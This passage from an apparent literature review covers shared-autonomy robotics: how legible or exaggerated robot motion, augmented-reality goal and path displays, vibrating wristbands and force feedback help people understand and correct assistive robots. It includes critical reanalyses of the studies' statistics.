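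Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that people would trust a competent robot and wait longer before correcting it. They suggest that people hold such a robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. People who expected to correct most trials may also have waited until the arm had carried the shape nearly all the way, because that left them less to do.

Participants also made needless corrections. They stepped in on 9.8% of the trials in which the competent robot would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the less competent one. The rate varied widely among people who supervised the competent robot, so a few of them may account for much of the difference.

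The paper's result on withheld corrections needs more caution because it conflicts with another figure in the same paper. The paper reports that people failed to correct 11.3% of the less competent robot's failures and 2.8% of the competent robot's. Each person with the less competent robot saw 48 trials that were heading for failure and 16 that were heading for success. Missing 11.3% of the 48 would leave about five failures uncorrected, alongside at most 16 successes. Failures would then make up at least a quarter of all uncorrected trials, but the paper reports that share as 4.1%.

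The numbers fit if the labels of these two measures are swapped. Missing 4.1% of 48 failures leaves two uncorrected, alongside nearly 16 successes, so failures make up about 11% of the total. The swap also makes the competent robot's figures consistent and brings the rates closer to the number of corrections in the appendix, which lists 1,411 for the less competent robot. The published rates allow only about 1,290.

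On this reading, people missed about 7% of the competent robot's failures and 4% of the other robot's, which reverses the published conclusion and matches the researchers' prediction. It would also mean that a good record gave people some false confidence, at least at first. The difference in missed failures had a p-value of 0.022 over the whole session, 0.054 without the first four trials, and 0.51 without the first eight.

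Under either reading, legibility had no significant effect on missed or needless corrections. With ten people per condition, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest effect. The kind of mistake also matters, because exaggeration helps an observer tell one hole from another, but half of the failures ended just beside the correct hole, and a clear movement toward that spot looks much like one toward the hole. Participants also lost little by waiting, because they could take hold of the arm at any moment and had no other task to finish.

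Legible motion seemed to weaken the link between how hard people pushed and how precisely they placed the shape. With the less competent robot, the correlation was 0.18 for predictable motion and 0.01 for legible motion. But this was the only one of 11 comparisons with a p-value below 0.05, and its p-value of 0.0075 would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) went on to analyse 3,585 corrections by 120 people doing the same task. Many had waited until the end of the movement. The researchers trained a model to predict when someone would step in, using seven features of the robot's motion, and then removed one feature at a time to measure how much the predictions worsened. Efficiency and movement straight toward the goal were among the features that mattered at some stages, but the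 paper's discussion does not name legibility as one of them. This doesn't show that people ignored legibility, because the legibility score and the efficiency feature both depend on path length, so a model that loses one can still use the other.

Early corrections were more useful to the robot. When someone took hold of the arm before the last tenth of its path, the timing of the correction and the direction of the first push together gave a better estimate of the intended goal than either alone. Timing no longer helped once the data included corrections from that last tenth, when the person's hand was usually already close to the goal.

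### Assistance that exaggerates

In shared autonomy, the user is already steering when the arm's motion shows which goal it has inferred. In *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022) used exaggerated assistance to teach people how to steer so that the robot would interpret their inputs correctly.

Inexperienced users tend to push the joystick straight at the object they want. When a fork lies beside a spoon, a push straight at the fork is weak evidence that the user wants it. In the earlier example, it only doubled the odds. A push that leans away from the spoon is a slightly odder way to reach for the fork, but it might have a probability of 0.5 if the user wants the fork and 0.1 if they want the spoon, which would multiply the odds of the fork by five. The robot can compute which pushes are most informative from its model of the user, but the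 user has to find them by trial and error.

At each moment, Jonnavittula and Losey's robot takes its best guess, g*, and looks for the movement that would have been the most convincing evidence for g* if the user had made it:

choose a to maximise P(a | g*) / Σ P(a | g), subject to V − Q(a) ≤ ε

The sum runs over all candidate goals. V is the best score the robot can still achieve for g*, and Q(a) is the score if it makes movement a now and acts optimally afterwards, so V − Q(a) is how much the detour lowers the score. The limit ε is similar to the trust region in legible motion planning, but it applies to each step instead of the whole path. If ε is zero, the arm only assists. In the experiment, ε started at 0.04 and shrank to zero as the arm approached the object. The robot then blended this movement with the user's command.

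Users who copy the arm learn to give clearer commands. Jonnavittula and Losey show that the expected number of uninformative inputs eventually stops growing for these users, but keeps growing at least logarithmically with the number of attempts for users who have to explore on their own. The result depends on people copying the arm, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

Twenty-seven people each used one of three versions of the system, which gave ordinary assistance, ordinary assistance plus instructions written by online workers, or exaggerated assistance. Participants reached for a soup can or a notepad in three layouts, with the objects closer together each time. An attempt counted as a success if the person completed the task with fewer joystick inputs than the average across all participants. Exaggerated assistance had a higher success rate than ordinary assistance in all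 three layouts, and a higher rate than written instructions in the two harder ones.

Participants also steered without assistance in a new layout, before and after this training. If they had learned to push more informatively, the robot should have become more confident about their goal, but its confidence rose by only 2% to 4% in every group. The researchers suggest that people saw no reason to exaggerate when the arm simply followed their commands. The first part may also have mainly measured help rather than learning, because an arm that helps steer can reduce the number of inputs even if the user learns nothing.

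When the rule was arbitrary, exaggeration again did best. In the last part, small left-and-right movements of the joystick meant "open the drawer" and larger ones meant "reach for the soup can". People who had felt the arm make these movements did significantly better than those who had read about them.

Eight of the nine people who received exaggerated assistance adapted within one or two attempts. The ninth never adapted and kept pushing the opposite way to cancel the robot's swing and go straight to the object.

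Liu and colleagues use nearly the same calculation to show users what the robot has inferred. Their robot divides the probability that someone who wanted the inferred goal would make a movement by the probability that someone who wanted the most easily confused alternative would make it. It multiplies the logarithm of this ratio by a weight and adds the result to a score for progress toward the goal. With only two objects, this ratio and Jonnavittula and Losey's fraction rank movements in the same order. The main difference is that Liu and colleagues trade clarity against progress, while Jonnavittula and Losey limit the detour.

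In the simulation, participants with ordinary assistance could name the inferred goal little better than chance. With legible assistance, participants named it correctly in 96 out of 100 trials at a medium weight and 99 at a high one. They thought the robot had understood them in 38 trials with ordinary assistance, and in 96 and 99 with the legible versions. They also steered less with legible assistance. The higher weight did not further improve how well they felt they worked with the robot, which they rated at about 7 out of 10 at both weights, and some found the robot overly assertive.

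These answers may overstate how well people read the motion, because participants knew which object they wanted. If the robot had usually guessed right by the halfway point, participants could have scored well by assuming it had, without working out where the arm was going.

In a second experiment, 15 people steered a real arm toward one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. With legible assistance, their rating of how intuitive the robot was rose from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10, and their average joystick input fell by 27%. The task took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The average overstates the reduction in input because the input was spread over a longer trip. Multiplying the averages by the durations suggests that people gave about 18% less input in total. Stopping the arm midway could have been unsafe, so the researchers did not ask participants which box the robot had inferred. The evidence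 that users recognised its guess therefore comes only from the simulation.

### Exaggerating a wrong guess

Both kinds of exaggerated assistance follow the robot's best guess, even when it is wrong. Jonnavittula and Losey limit how far the arm can detour, but the limit does not depend on the robot's confidence. An arm that is 51% confident that the user wants the spoon can swing out as far as one that is 99% confident, so the user can see what the robot has guessed but not how confident it is. Liu and colleagues try to convey confidence through the assistant's share of the steering, but they did not test whether users noticed.

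A clear movement toward the wrong object should at least prompt an earlier correction, but that saves little distance. In the earlier worked example, the fork and spoon are two units apart and about ten units from the gripper. Suppose the person wants the fork and the robot goes for the spoon. If the arm moves straight and the person redirects it halfway, the whole trip is 10.2 units. If the arm swings out and the person redirects it halfway, the trip is 11.2 units. Even if the swing lets the person redirect the arm after a quarter of the way, the trip is 10.5 units, slightly less than the 10.6 units for a straight movement redirected after three quarters.

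The correction can also be hard to carry out. In Liu and colleagues' system, the assistant's share of the steering rises from 0.4 to as much as 0.8 when it is confident and close to the inferred goal. At 0.8, if the user and the assistant push in opposite directions at 5 centimetres a second each, the arm still moves toward the wrong object at 3 centimetres a second. The user regains the larger share only when the robot's confidence falls. If confidence starts at 95% and each opposing nudge halves the odds, as in the fork and spoon example, the user needs four nudges to bring it below 60%, where the assistant's share returns to 0.4.

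A correct guess can also cause problems if the user mistakes the exaggerated motion for an error. Suppose the robot has correctly inferred that the user wants the fork, and it swings wide on the side away from the spoon. A user who tries to straighten the path, like the ninth participant, has to push toward the spoon. The robot would treat that push as evidence for the spoon and could abandon its correct guess, even though the user objected only to the path.

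None of the experiments with exaggerated assistance analysed the robot's wrong guesses separately. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, whose participants watched many legible movements toward wrong holes and did not correct them detectably earlier or more reliably than less legible ones. These participants were supervising the arm, not steering it, so they could not feel it resist their input. A joystick user might feel that resistance and notice a wrong movement sooner. But in Liu and colleagues' system, the robot takes full control as soon as the user lets go, so a user who lets go because they wrongly believe it has inferred the right goal no longer feels any resistance.

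## Goal markers and planned paths in augmented reality

A display can reveal the inferred goal without making the arm take a detour. Augmented reality draws computer graphics over a person's view of the real scene, so a designer can put a marker on the object itself. Brooks and Szafir used augmented reality to study how much people need to see before they let an assistant continue. Earlier experiments had found that people often hesitate to accept help with steering a robot, even when it makes them more efficient. Brooks and Szafir suspected that this was partly because users did not understand what the assistant was trying to do.

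### A sphere around the goal, and the hand's next positions

Participants wore a Microsoft HoloLens, a headset with see-through lenses, and used a PlayStation controller to steer the arm of a Fetch robot toward four objects on a table. When the probability that an object was the user's goal passed 50%, the assistant began to help, and the headset drew a sphere around that object. Only one object could be above 50% at a time, so the user never saw two spheres. The sphere did not show how high the probability was.

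A second version of the display added the planned path. For each object, the assistant had a grasp recorded by an expert and stored as two or three positions of the robot's hand. The headset drew a virtual copy of the hand at each remaining position, showing the user the route and the side from which the hand would grasp the object. The drawings showed only the assistant's plan, while the arm followed a blend of the user's and the assistant's commands, so a user who steered elsewhere could pull it off the displayed path.

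Brooks and Szafir divided 27 people into three groups. One group saw no display of the assistant's intent, another saw the sphere, and the third saw the sphere and the path. Everyone wore the headset, which showed a letter naming the next object to grasp, so discomfort from the headset cannot explain the differences between groups. Each participant first grasped all four objects without assistance, then grasped them again at each of three levels of assistance, in random order. The assistant's share of the steering, α, was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.99.

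| | No display | Goal only | Goal and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the motion without user input | 33% | 39% | 58% |
| Predictability rating (out of 5) | 2.22 | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 63 | 65 | 77 |

People who saw both the goal and the path yielded for significantly more of the motion than people who saw no display (p = 0.010), but people who saw only the goal did not (p = 0.694). The predictability rating, which combined "I understood why the robot moved the way it did" and "I found the robot's movement predictable", also rose significantly for goal and path (p = 0.031) but barely changed for the goal alone (p = 0.992). Usability did not differ significantly (p = 0.181), and neither did the number of failed grasps.

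Assistance reduced the number of actions users needed at the two higher levels, whichever display they saw. A successful grasp took an average of 89 user actions without assistance, 85 when α was 0.25, 65 when it was 0.5 and 44 when it was 0.99. The unassisted round always came first, so practice could explain some of the reduction. But users needed almost as many actions at α = 0.25 as they did without assistance, which suggests that practice alone made little difference.

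With about nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The 95% confidence intervals here are rough estimates from the published test statistics. The sphere alone raised yielding by 6 percentage points (interval about −11 to 23), so it may have done nothing or helped almost as much as the two displays together appeared to. Showing both goal and path raised usability by 14 points (interval about −2 to 30), so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that people found the system no easier to use.

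Brooks and Szafir also compared each display only with no display, and did not test whether adding the path to the sphere made a difference. Comparing yielding directly between the group that saw the sphere alone and the group that saw both, using the same statistics, gives a p-value of about 0.03, which rises to about 0.07 after correcting for comparisons among three groups. This is a promising sign that the path matters, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

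### Why the goal alone might not be enough

Brooks and Szafir suggest that users may need to understand both the target and the route before a display helps them. For example, a joint limit may force the arm to swing away from the right object. A user who sees only the sphere marking the target may then steer back toward the object, working against an assistant that has guessed correctly. If the display also showed the hand's next positions, the user could see that the route leads back to the object.

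The user and the assistant can also disagree about the grip. A sphere around the houseplant, one of the objects on the table, does not show whether the hand will approach from the side or from above. A user who has a different grip in mind may keep steering even though the assistant has the right object. At each update, Brooks and Szafir's model of the user allowed a 1% chance that the user had switched to another grip on the same object, and no chance that they had switched to another object.

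Zolotas, Wonsick and colleagues (2021), in *Motion Polytopes in Virtual Reality for Shared Control in Remote Manipulation Applications*, likewise observe that users may reject help toward the correct goal unless feedback reassures them. Their system displays the arm's limits instead of its path. In a virtual-reality headset, the user sees a solid shape around the tool that contains all the movements the arm can make without hitting an obstacle or exceeding a joint limit. The shape shrinks as the tool approaches the inferred goal, which guides the user toward it. A display like this could show users why the arm cannot take the direct route, which a planned path does not show.

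The researchers tested the system with people who steered an arm to tighten bolts. The results supported using the shape to guide the arm, but suggested that people would need more experience with it to benefit fully from seeing it. They had chosen the graphics with the help of a pilot study, because an operator tracking every joint limit and obstacle separately could face dozens of variables at once.

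The detour explanation is plausible, but Brooks and Szafir did not test it directly. If it is correct, the path should increase yielding much more during detours than when the arm heads straight for the object, but the paper gives only averages over whole grasps. Also, no group saw the path without the sphere. The path ends at the object, so it also reveals the goal, and the sphere may have added little.

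A goal marker may also help people without increasing yielding. Someone who sees the sphere around the wrong object can correct the assistant and then keep steering until the hand closes, which would not count as an improvement in yielding. In 2026, Belsare and colleagues found that showing a single inferred goal was enough to improve intent alignment.

### Did people let go at the right moments?

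Brooks and Szafir interpret the rise in yielding as evidence that people became more willing to hand over control. That interpretation is reasonable, but the rise does not show that people's trust was better calibrated.

Two groups of users can yield equally often on average but respond differently to the assistant's mistakes. In an invented example, the assistant has the right goal for 80% of the motion. The first group yields for 70% of the time when the goal is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, which is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58% of the motion overall. The second group ignores whether the sphere is on the right object and yields for 58% of the time in either case, so its average is the same. The first group uses the display to decide when to yield, while the second is falsely confident whenever the assistant is wrong.

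The experiment could have separated the two cases, because the letter in the headset specified which object the participant was supposed to want. Comparing that object with the assistant's inferred goal at each moment would have shown when the guess was right. But the paper doesn't report how often the assistant guessed correctly or how yielding differed between right and wrong guesses.

The grasp results give indirect evidence that wrong guesses almost never stopped people from eventually getting the object. Participants could fail four times on an object before the experimenters moved on, and only one of the 324 assisted grasps reached that limit. That participant had no display and the highest level of assistance. Wrong guesses may still have led to wasted movement or failed first attempts, which the yielding figure leaves out.

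People may also stop steering for reasons other than trust, such as to look at the graphics or wait to see what the arm does. At α = 0.99, their commands have almost no direct effect on the arm, so they lose little by stopping.

At α = 0.25, by contrast, letting go slows the arm to a quarter of the assistant's commanded speed. Suppose the arm has 40 centimetres to travel, and both user and assistant command 4 centimetres a second in the same direction. If the user steers for the first half and then lets go, the first half takes 5 seconds and the second takes 20, so the user has yielded for half the distance but 80% of the time. If Brooks and Szafir counted time, as their wording suggests, the slower motion would have magnified small differences in willingness to let go. All three groups used the same levels of assistance, so this would not by itself have favoured one display, but it makes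 the gap between 33% and 58% harder to interpret.

The predictability ratings suggest that people with the path display felt they understood the motion better, but someone can understand why an arm is moving toward the spoon and still fail to stop it. People also gave the ratings after each round, so their answers may partly reflect how well the task went, as the coffee-shop experiment suggests.

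### A wheelchair that displays its corrections

A display can also explain an assistant that does not infer a destination. Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris (2018), in *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance*, fitted a robotic wheelchair with a HoloLens. The chair projects the driver's joystick command a short way into the future and checks for collisions. If the way is clear, the command goes straight to the motors. If not, the controller scores many alternative combinations of forward speed v and turning speed ω, and carries out the best one:

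score = 1.2 × clearance + 0.9 × exp(−|ω − ω_user|) + 0.4 × exp(−|v − v_user|)

Clearance measures the distance from obstacles on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two terms are largest when the alternative stays close to the driver's command. Suppose a driver heads straight for a door frame. Keeping to the command, with a clearance of 0.2, would score 0.24 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.54. Turning by an extra 0.5 radians a second at the same speed, with a clearance of 0.9, would score about 1.08 + 0.55 + 0.4 = 2.03. The chair therefore turns, and a driver who has not noticed the door frame may not know why.

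The headset showed four visual cues. Two arrows floated in front of the driver, a green one for the joystick command and a red one for the command the chair carried out. A grey path on the floor showed where the driver's own command would lead over the next two seconds, and green circles marked the places where this path met an obstacle. A large rear-view display, fed by a camera on the back of the seat, appeared above the driver's normal line of sight.

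The hand positions in the robot-arm experiment showed what the assistant planned to do, whereas the grey path showed where the chair would go if the controller did not change the driver's command. When the controller changed the command, the chair left the grey path, and the driver had to work out the correction from the two arrows.

In a pilot study, sixteen able-bodied people drove four rounds of an indoor course that included a doorway 90 centimetres wide and a corridor 110 centimetres wide, which they took both forwards and in reverse. One group saw the graphics in the first three rounds but not in the fourth. The other group wore the headset throughout but never saw the graphics.

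The group with graphics was slower in every round, including the fourth, when neither group had graphics, so visual distraction cannot be the whole explanation. Its members may have been slower drivers from the start, or the graphics may have interfered with learning to drive the chair. They improved more from their first round than the other group did, but they started with a slower time.

Zolotas and colleagues suspect that the placement of the graphics was partly to blame. The HoloLens could draw only within a window about 30 degrees wide and 17.5 degrees high, so a driver looking at the rear-view display could not see the markers on the floor. Some participants said they rarely noticed the floor graphics.

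Data on head direction support this. Drivers without graphics faced the places where the obstacle markers would have been for a median of 77.6% of the time. Drivers with the markers faced them for a median of only 32.6% of the time, and faced the rear-view display or the arrows for 48.4% of the time. The graphics seem to have drawn drivers' heads away from where they would naturally have looked. However, the headset recorded only head direction, so drivers may have glanced at the floor without moving their heads.

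Participants rated each cue from 1 to 5. The rear-view display averaged 4.1, the arrows 3.1, and the grey path and obstacle markers 2.4 each. Many people misunderstood the arrows and were unsure whether to steer to match the red one or treat both as background information. An arrow that shows a correction can easily look like an instruction, and a driver who takes it as one starts following the controller instead of checking it.

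Drivers turned their heads much less while reversing with the rear-view display, and this difference disappeared in the round without graphics. The display could therefore help people who cannot easily turn their necks. But it mainly showed the room behind the chair, and the cues that did convey something about the controller received middling or poor ratings. The display's popularity is therefore weak evidence that people want to see what an assistant is doing.

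Zolotas and colleagues recommend placing graphics where the driver can easily see them but they do not clutter the view needed for driving. They also favour cues with an obvious meaning, such as a highlighted obstacle, over low-level ones such as command arrows. The poor ratings for the obstacle markers are consistent with this advice if people disliked having to look for them, but the pilot study did not test the markers in a better position.

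Zolotas and Demiris (2020), in *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality*, continued the work with a HoloLens with added eye tracking. They reported that their approach helped people recover faster from adverse events associated with a mismatch between what the driver expected and what the chair did. Recovery time reflects correction more directly than the time for a whole course, since driver and controller may agree for most of the course. A display could slow ordinary driving a little and still help when something goes wrong.

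This result supports showing people how an assistant changes their commands, but as Brooks and Szafir point out, neither wheelchair system inferred a goal. A driver who recovers quickly has understood an obstacle or a correction, but might not notice if the chair had chosen the wrong room. Zolotas's thesis, *Explainable shared control in assistive robotics*, does include a method for inferring what drivers intend, but tested it on recorded data from people driving the wheelchair.

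### Which cues people keep when they can choose

The wheelchair's drivers had to take all four cues or none, but the 18 participants in *Human Preferred Augmented Reality Visual Cues for Remote Robot Manipulation Assistance* (Unni Krishnan, Lin and Li, 2023) could choose which cues to use. They used a handheld controller to guide a robot arm around a box, pick up an object and put it in a container. They watched camera video on a desktop monitor with the graphics drawn over it, so a headset's narrow field of view was not an issue.

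The arm had four levels of autonomy. In direct control, the person did everything. In assisted control, the robot restricted the person's movements to keep the arm away from obstacles and guide it toward the object. In shared control, the robot took over to avoid obstacles and to grasp or place the object. In supervisory control, it planned and carried out the whole task while the person watched.

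As the robot did more, people wanted fewer cues about how to do the task and more about what the robot was doing. In direct control, all 18 participants wanted detailed obstacle warnings and a signal that the gripper was in a good position to grasp. In supervisory control, 15 chose no obstacle cue and 14 chose no target cue. Participants felt the robot would handle both. In assisted control, some also said they wanted as little visual clutter on the screen as possible.

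The planned path remained popular at every control level that involved autonomy. People could choose to have the robot's intent shown as a planned path, as an arrow for its current direction, or not at all. Fourteen chose the path in assisted control, almost all did in shared control, and 16 did in supervisory control. This agrees with the result for the robot arm in the headset experiment, although it measures what people prefer and not whether they notice mistakes.

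In shared control, most participants also kept a highlight on the target, to make sure the robot was helping in the right place. This was roughly the combination that had worked best for Brooks and Szafir. In supervisory control, most kept the path and dropped the highlight, perhaps because a complete path already shows where the arm will end up.

But the task had only one object and one container, so the robot had little chance to choose the wrong target. On a crowded table, where a path might end between a fork and a spoon, people might want the highlight back.

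People also needed to know when the robot was in control. In shared control, they ranked the signal that autonomy was active as more useful than the display of the robot's intent, and 17 of the 18 chose the most conspicuous version, coloured bars along both sides of the camera view. The signal helped them judge when to take over again. In assisted control, where the robot only restricted their movements, half preferred a small light. How conspicuous the signal should be can therefore depend on the level of autonomy.

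The order of the experiment may have influenced these preferences. Participants chose cues after watching a video, chose again after trying them, and made a final choice after using a set recommended by five experienced operators. In the three modes with autonomy, their choices changed little after the first trial. Most changes came after participants tried the recommended set, and brought their choices closer to it. Perhaps people had to try a sparser display to find out they preferred it. They may also have deferred to the experts.

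Unni Krishnan and colleagues support the recommendations with measurements of pupil size, which tends to increase under stress. In shared control, these measurements indicated a significantly lower mental workload with the recommended cues than with the cues participants had chosen earlier. However, participants used the recommended cues second, on layouts they had just completed with their own, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. For a fair comparison, half of the participants should have started with the recommended cues.

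## Augmented reality combined with a vibrating wristband

The sphere displayed in Brooks and Szafir's headset did not show how confident the assistant was, and it was no use to anyone looking elsewhere. Mullen and colleagues, who want robots to show their alternatives and ask for help when unsure, designed a system to address both problems.

The main example is a robot arm that carries a coffee cup to some shelves while a person corrects its course with a joystick. The robot may already be certain that the cup belongs on the shelves, but have no evidence about which shelf, or whether the cup should stand upright or lie on its side. If a display showed only the robot's best guess, the person could not tell which parts of it were certain. They might keep steering toward the shelves unnecessarily, or turn to other work while the choice of shelf was still open.

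### Paths that brighten and fade

A HoloLens headset shows the user a path from the gripper to each candidate goal. Spheres mark positions along each path, and arrows show the orientation the gripper would have at each position. A path turns from dull grey to bright orange as the robot's estimate of that goal's probability rises to one, and disappears as the estimate falls to zero.

The cup task starts with eight equally likely candidate goals, so the user first sees eight paths of the same shade. Pushing the joystick down makes the paths to the top shelf fade. If the paths that stay bright differ only in whether the cup ends up upright, the user can see which correction is still needed.

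The colour scale makes the options hardest to see when the robot has the least information about what the user wants. With eight equally likely goals, each has a probability of only 12.5%, so every path starts near the dull end.

### When the wristband prompts the user

Mullen and colleagues call the headset display passive because it informs only people who are looking at it. They added an active prompt, a wristband that interrupts people who are looking elsewhere. One motor tightens a cord to squeeze the wrist gently, and six smaller motors around the band vibrate in patterns.

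Prompting the user at every doubt would defeat the purpose of letting them look away. While the arm is far from the shelves, it can move in much the same direction whichever shelf is right. The choice becomes urgent when the paths to the shelves diverge. To find these moments, the robot calculates how critical its current state s is:

C(s) = Σ b(g) × [Q_g(s, a_g) − Q_g(s, a_r)]

The sum runs over all candidate goals, and b(g) is the probability of goal g. The best move for that goal is a_g, and a_r is the robot's move, a compromise between the likely goals. Q_g is again the negative squared distance left to g. C(s) is therefore the expected loss from compromising, and the wristband prompts the user when C(s) exceeds a threshold.

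This example is calculated from the formula and does not come from the paper. Suppose the top shelf is at (10, 1) and the bottom shelf at (10, −1), both are equally likely, and each move has a length of 1. From (0, 0), the compromise takes the gripper to (1, 0), where the squared distance to either shelf is 9² + 1² = 82. A move straight toward the correct shelf would leave a distance of √101 − 1, or about 9.05, and a squared distance of about 81.90. The score is the difference between the squared distances, about 0.10.

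At (9, 0), the compromise takes the gripper to (10, 0), halfway between the shelves, with a squared distance of 1 to each. A move straight toward the correct shelf would leave a distance of √2 − 1, or about 0.41, which squares to 0.17, so the score is now about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the wristband would not vibrate until the gripper reached (9, 0). Waiting that long adds little distance in this layout, since the trip grows from 10.05 to 10.41 if the person answers at (9, 0).

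The score also depends on how uncertain the robot is. If the top shelf had a probability of 0.9 at (9, 0), the score would be only 0.27, and the user would get no prompt.

The wristband therefore gives no warning when the robot is confidently wrong. If the robot gave the wrong shelf a probability of 0.99, the score at (9, 0) would be about 0.03. The wristband would not vibrate as the arm carried the cup to the wrong shelf, and a user who had learned to rely on the prompts might not look up until the cup got there.

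Mullen and colleagues adapted the idea of critical states from *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018). In that paper, a state is critical if the best action is much better than the average one, as when a self-driving car must brake for the vehicle ahead. Huang and colleagues proposed showing people how a robot acts in these states before they use it, so that they know when to take over. Mullen's score is narrower, because it falls to zero once the robot is certain of the goal, even if the next move is delicate.

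One of Huang's results suggests that users might not notice a missing prompt. In an online study with 72 participants, people who saw a robot make a wrong move in a critical state of the video game Pong trusted it significantly less than people who saw only correct moves. Others saw a set of critical states with an important one left out, which implied that the robot did not recognise it as critical. Their trust ratings were not significantly lower, although each group had only about a dozen people.

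### Which direction to suggest

The vibration also suggests how to respond. When the top and bottom motors alternate, the user should steer up or down, and when the left and right motors alternate, left or right. A third pattern runs in a circle around the wrist. The robot chooses the prompt u whose answer it expects to reveal most about the goal:

information = Σ_a Σ_g b(g) × P(a | u, g) × log₂ [P(a | u, g) / P(a | u)]

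Here a is one of the two answers to the prompt. P(a | u, g) is the chance that a person who wants g would give that answer, and P(a | u) is the average of that chance over all goals, weighted by each goal's probability.

In the shelf example at (9, 0), a person who wants the top shelf would end up at a squared distance of 1 from it by steering up and 5 by steering down. If the constant β in the user model is 1, this person steers up with probability 0.98, and someone who wants the bottom shelf does so with probability 0.02. The person's response to an up-or-down prompt therefore gives the robot 0.87 bits of information, and one bit would settle the choice completely. A prompt to steer forward or back would give it no information, because both people would steer forward. The robot therefore vibrates the top and bottom of the wristband.

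This calculation assumes that people answer with one of the two suggested movements, but in the experiment they could steer however they liked.

Under this model, the answer is worth the same 0.87 bits at (0, 0), because steering up or down changes the squared distances by the same amount there. The robot delays the prompt because it does not need the answer yet, and the user may provide it in the meantime without being asked. A designer might still prefer to ask at the start, before the user turns to other work.

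### Four kinds of feedback and a distracting game

Ten people tried the system. They steered the arm with a joystick while playing a computer game in which they scored points by keeping the mouse pointer on a moving target. The screen stood at a right angle to the robot, so they could not concentrate on both at once.

Each participant used four kinds of feedback, in an order that varied from person to person. One was an ordinary display on the same screen as the game, which showed the probability of each goal and a text alert in critical states. The other three were the headset alone, the wristband alone, and both together.

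Participants did four tasks with each kind of feedback. They placed the cup on a shelf, guided the arm around an obstacle, and showed the robot where on the shelves to put a bottle of glue. The fourth task began like the glue task, but halfway through, the robot lost its belief about the goal and had to relearn it.

This last task tests whether feedback can bring back a user who had good reason to stop watching. Someone who had seen a single bright path and returned to the game would not see the other paths reappear, but would feel the wristband vibrate. But the robot became uncertain in this task, so the task does not test the more dangerous case where the robot becomes confident of a wrong goal. The paper also pools most of its results across the four tasks, so it does not show how much the wristband helped in this one.

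Mullen and colleagues expected people to spend less time using the joystick with the headset, because they could stop once they saw that the robot had understood. This happened only in the obstacle task. Across all four tasks, joystick time with the headset alone did not differ significantly from the time with the screen (p = 0.55) or the wristband (p = 0.93).

People scored significantly higher on the game in the two conditions with the wristband than in the two without it (p < 0.01), presumably because they could concentrate on the game until they felt a prompt. Adding the headset to the wristband made no significant difference to the game score (p = 0.65), but the combination had a shorter joystick time and a higher teaching efficiency than each of the other three conditions (p < 0.01 for both). Participants also preferred the combination.

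A plausible explanation is that the wristband signalled when to start correcting the robot and the headset showed when to stop. With the wristband alone, a user who had answered a prompt could not see whether the robot had understood. In *Wrist Vibration Feedback to Improve Operator Awareness in Collaborative Robotics*, Villani, Fenech and colleagues (2023) similarly recommend adding visual feedback to vibration where possible. The user's skill may also matter. In *Operator awareness in human–robot collaboration through wearable vibrotactile feedback*, Casalino, Messeri and colleagues (2018) used a vibrating ring to acknowledge the robot's prediction of the wearer's intention, and found it particularly helpful to unskilled people.

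The teaching result adds less than it seems to. Teaching efficiency is the robot's final probability for the correct goal divided by joystick time, so it rises when people steer for less time and reach the same probability. It can also rise when they reach a lower one. A person who brings the probability to 0.9 in 10 seconds scores 0.09 per second, while one who stops at 0.6 after 5 seconds scores 0.12. The paper gives the averages only as bars in a chart, so the size of the improvement is harder to judge than its statistical significance.

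### What the comparison leaves open

Every condition included some feedback, so the experiment compares displays with each other and cannot show that any of them is better than none. A robot that displayed nothing might have needed more steering than one with any of the four displays, but that steering might also have taken people less time than checking the screen did. Belsare and colleagues later included two conditions without feedback, one with assistance and one without.

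It is also unclear how much the headset contributed. The ordinary screen did about as well as the headset alone, and Mullen and colleagues suggest that a well-placed screen combined with the wristband might match their full system. With ten participants, though, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two displays were equally good. The screen also had text alerts, which the headset alone lacked, and these could have made up for a worse display.

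Several participants disliked wearing the headset for long, and one said that "the HoloLens is uncomfortable to wear." Mullen and colleagues acknowledge that this discomfort may have worsened the results for the headset. It cannot explain why the combination did best, since participants wore the headset in that condition too. But someone who needs a robot arm at every meal might have to wear the headset for far longer than they did.

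*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) compares a headset with a screen more evenly. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot in a mock search and rescue. Half saw the robot's position and planned path in a headset, and the other half saw the same information on a phone. The researchers paused the task three times to ask participants what they knew about the robot and their surroundings.

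At the first pause, 13 of the 15 people with the headset display knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with the phone (p = 0.02, though an exact test on these counts gives about 0.05). The groups did not differ significantly on the other two basic questions about the robot, or in workload or usability. The headset display also did not reliably help people predict what the robot would do next or notice hazards around them. Eye tracking showed that people looked at the map less with the headset display, but Qu and colleagues conclude that much of the attention this freed went to the other graphics instead of the room.

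The robot in this study displayed its own plans, so the results do not show whether a headset helps people notice a wrong guess about what they want. The phone group also wore a headset, which the researchers needed for tracking, so the study cannot show how much comfort matters.

### Force feedback and agreement

Mullen and colleagues did not measure whether people's commands conflicted less with the robot's. Zhang, Tron and Khurshid (2021), in *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation*, did measure this, using a control stick that pushes back. Twelve people flew a simulated drone among 45 trees to photograph four targets. At each moment, the software found the safe command closest to the user's own, meaning one that would not lead to a collision. The stick could then apply a force proportional to the difference:

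F = K × (safe command − user's command)

If the user commanded a forward acceleration of 3 toward a tree and the safe command was 1, the stick would push back with a force of 2K. If the command was safe, this force would be zero.

Each participant flew four times in each of four conditions, for 48 flights per condition. Without any assistance, 26 flights crashed. With the force alone, the drone still obeyed the user, and 8 flights crashed. In the other two conditions, one with the force and one without, the software replaced unsafe commands with safe ones, and no flights crashed.

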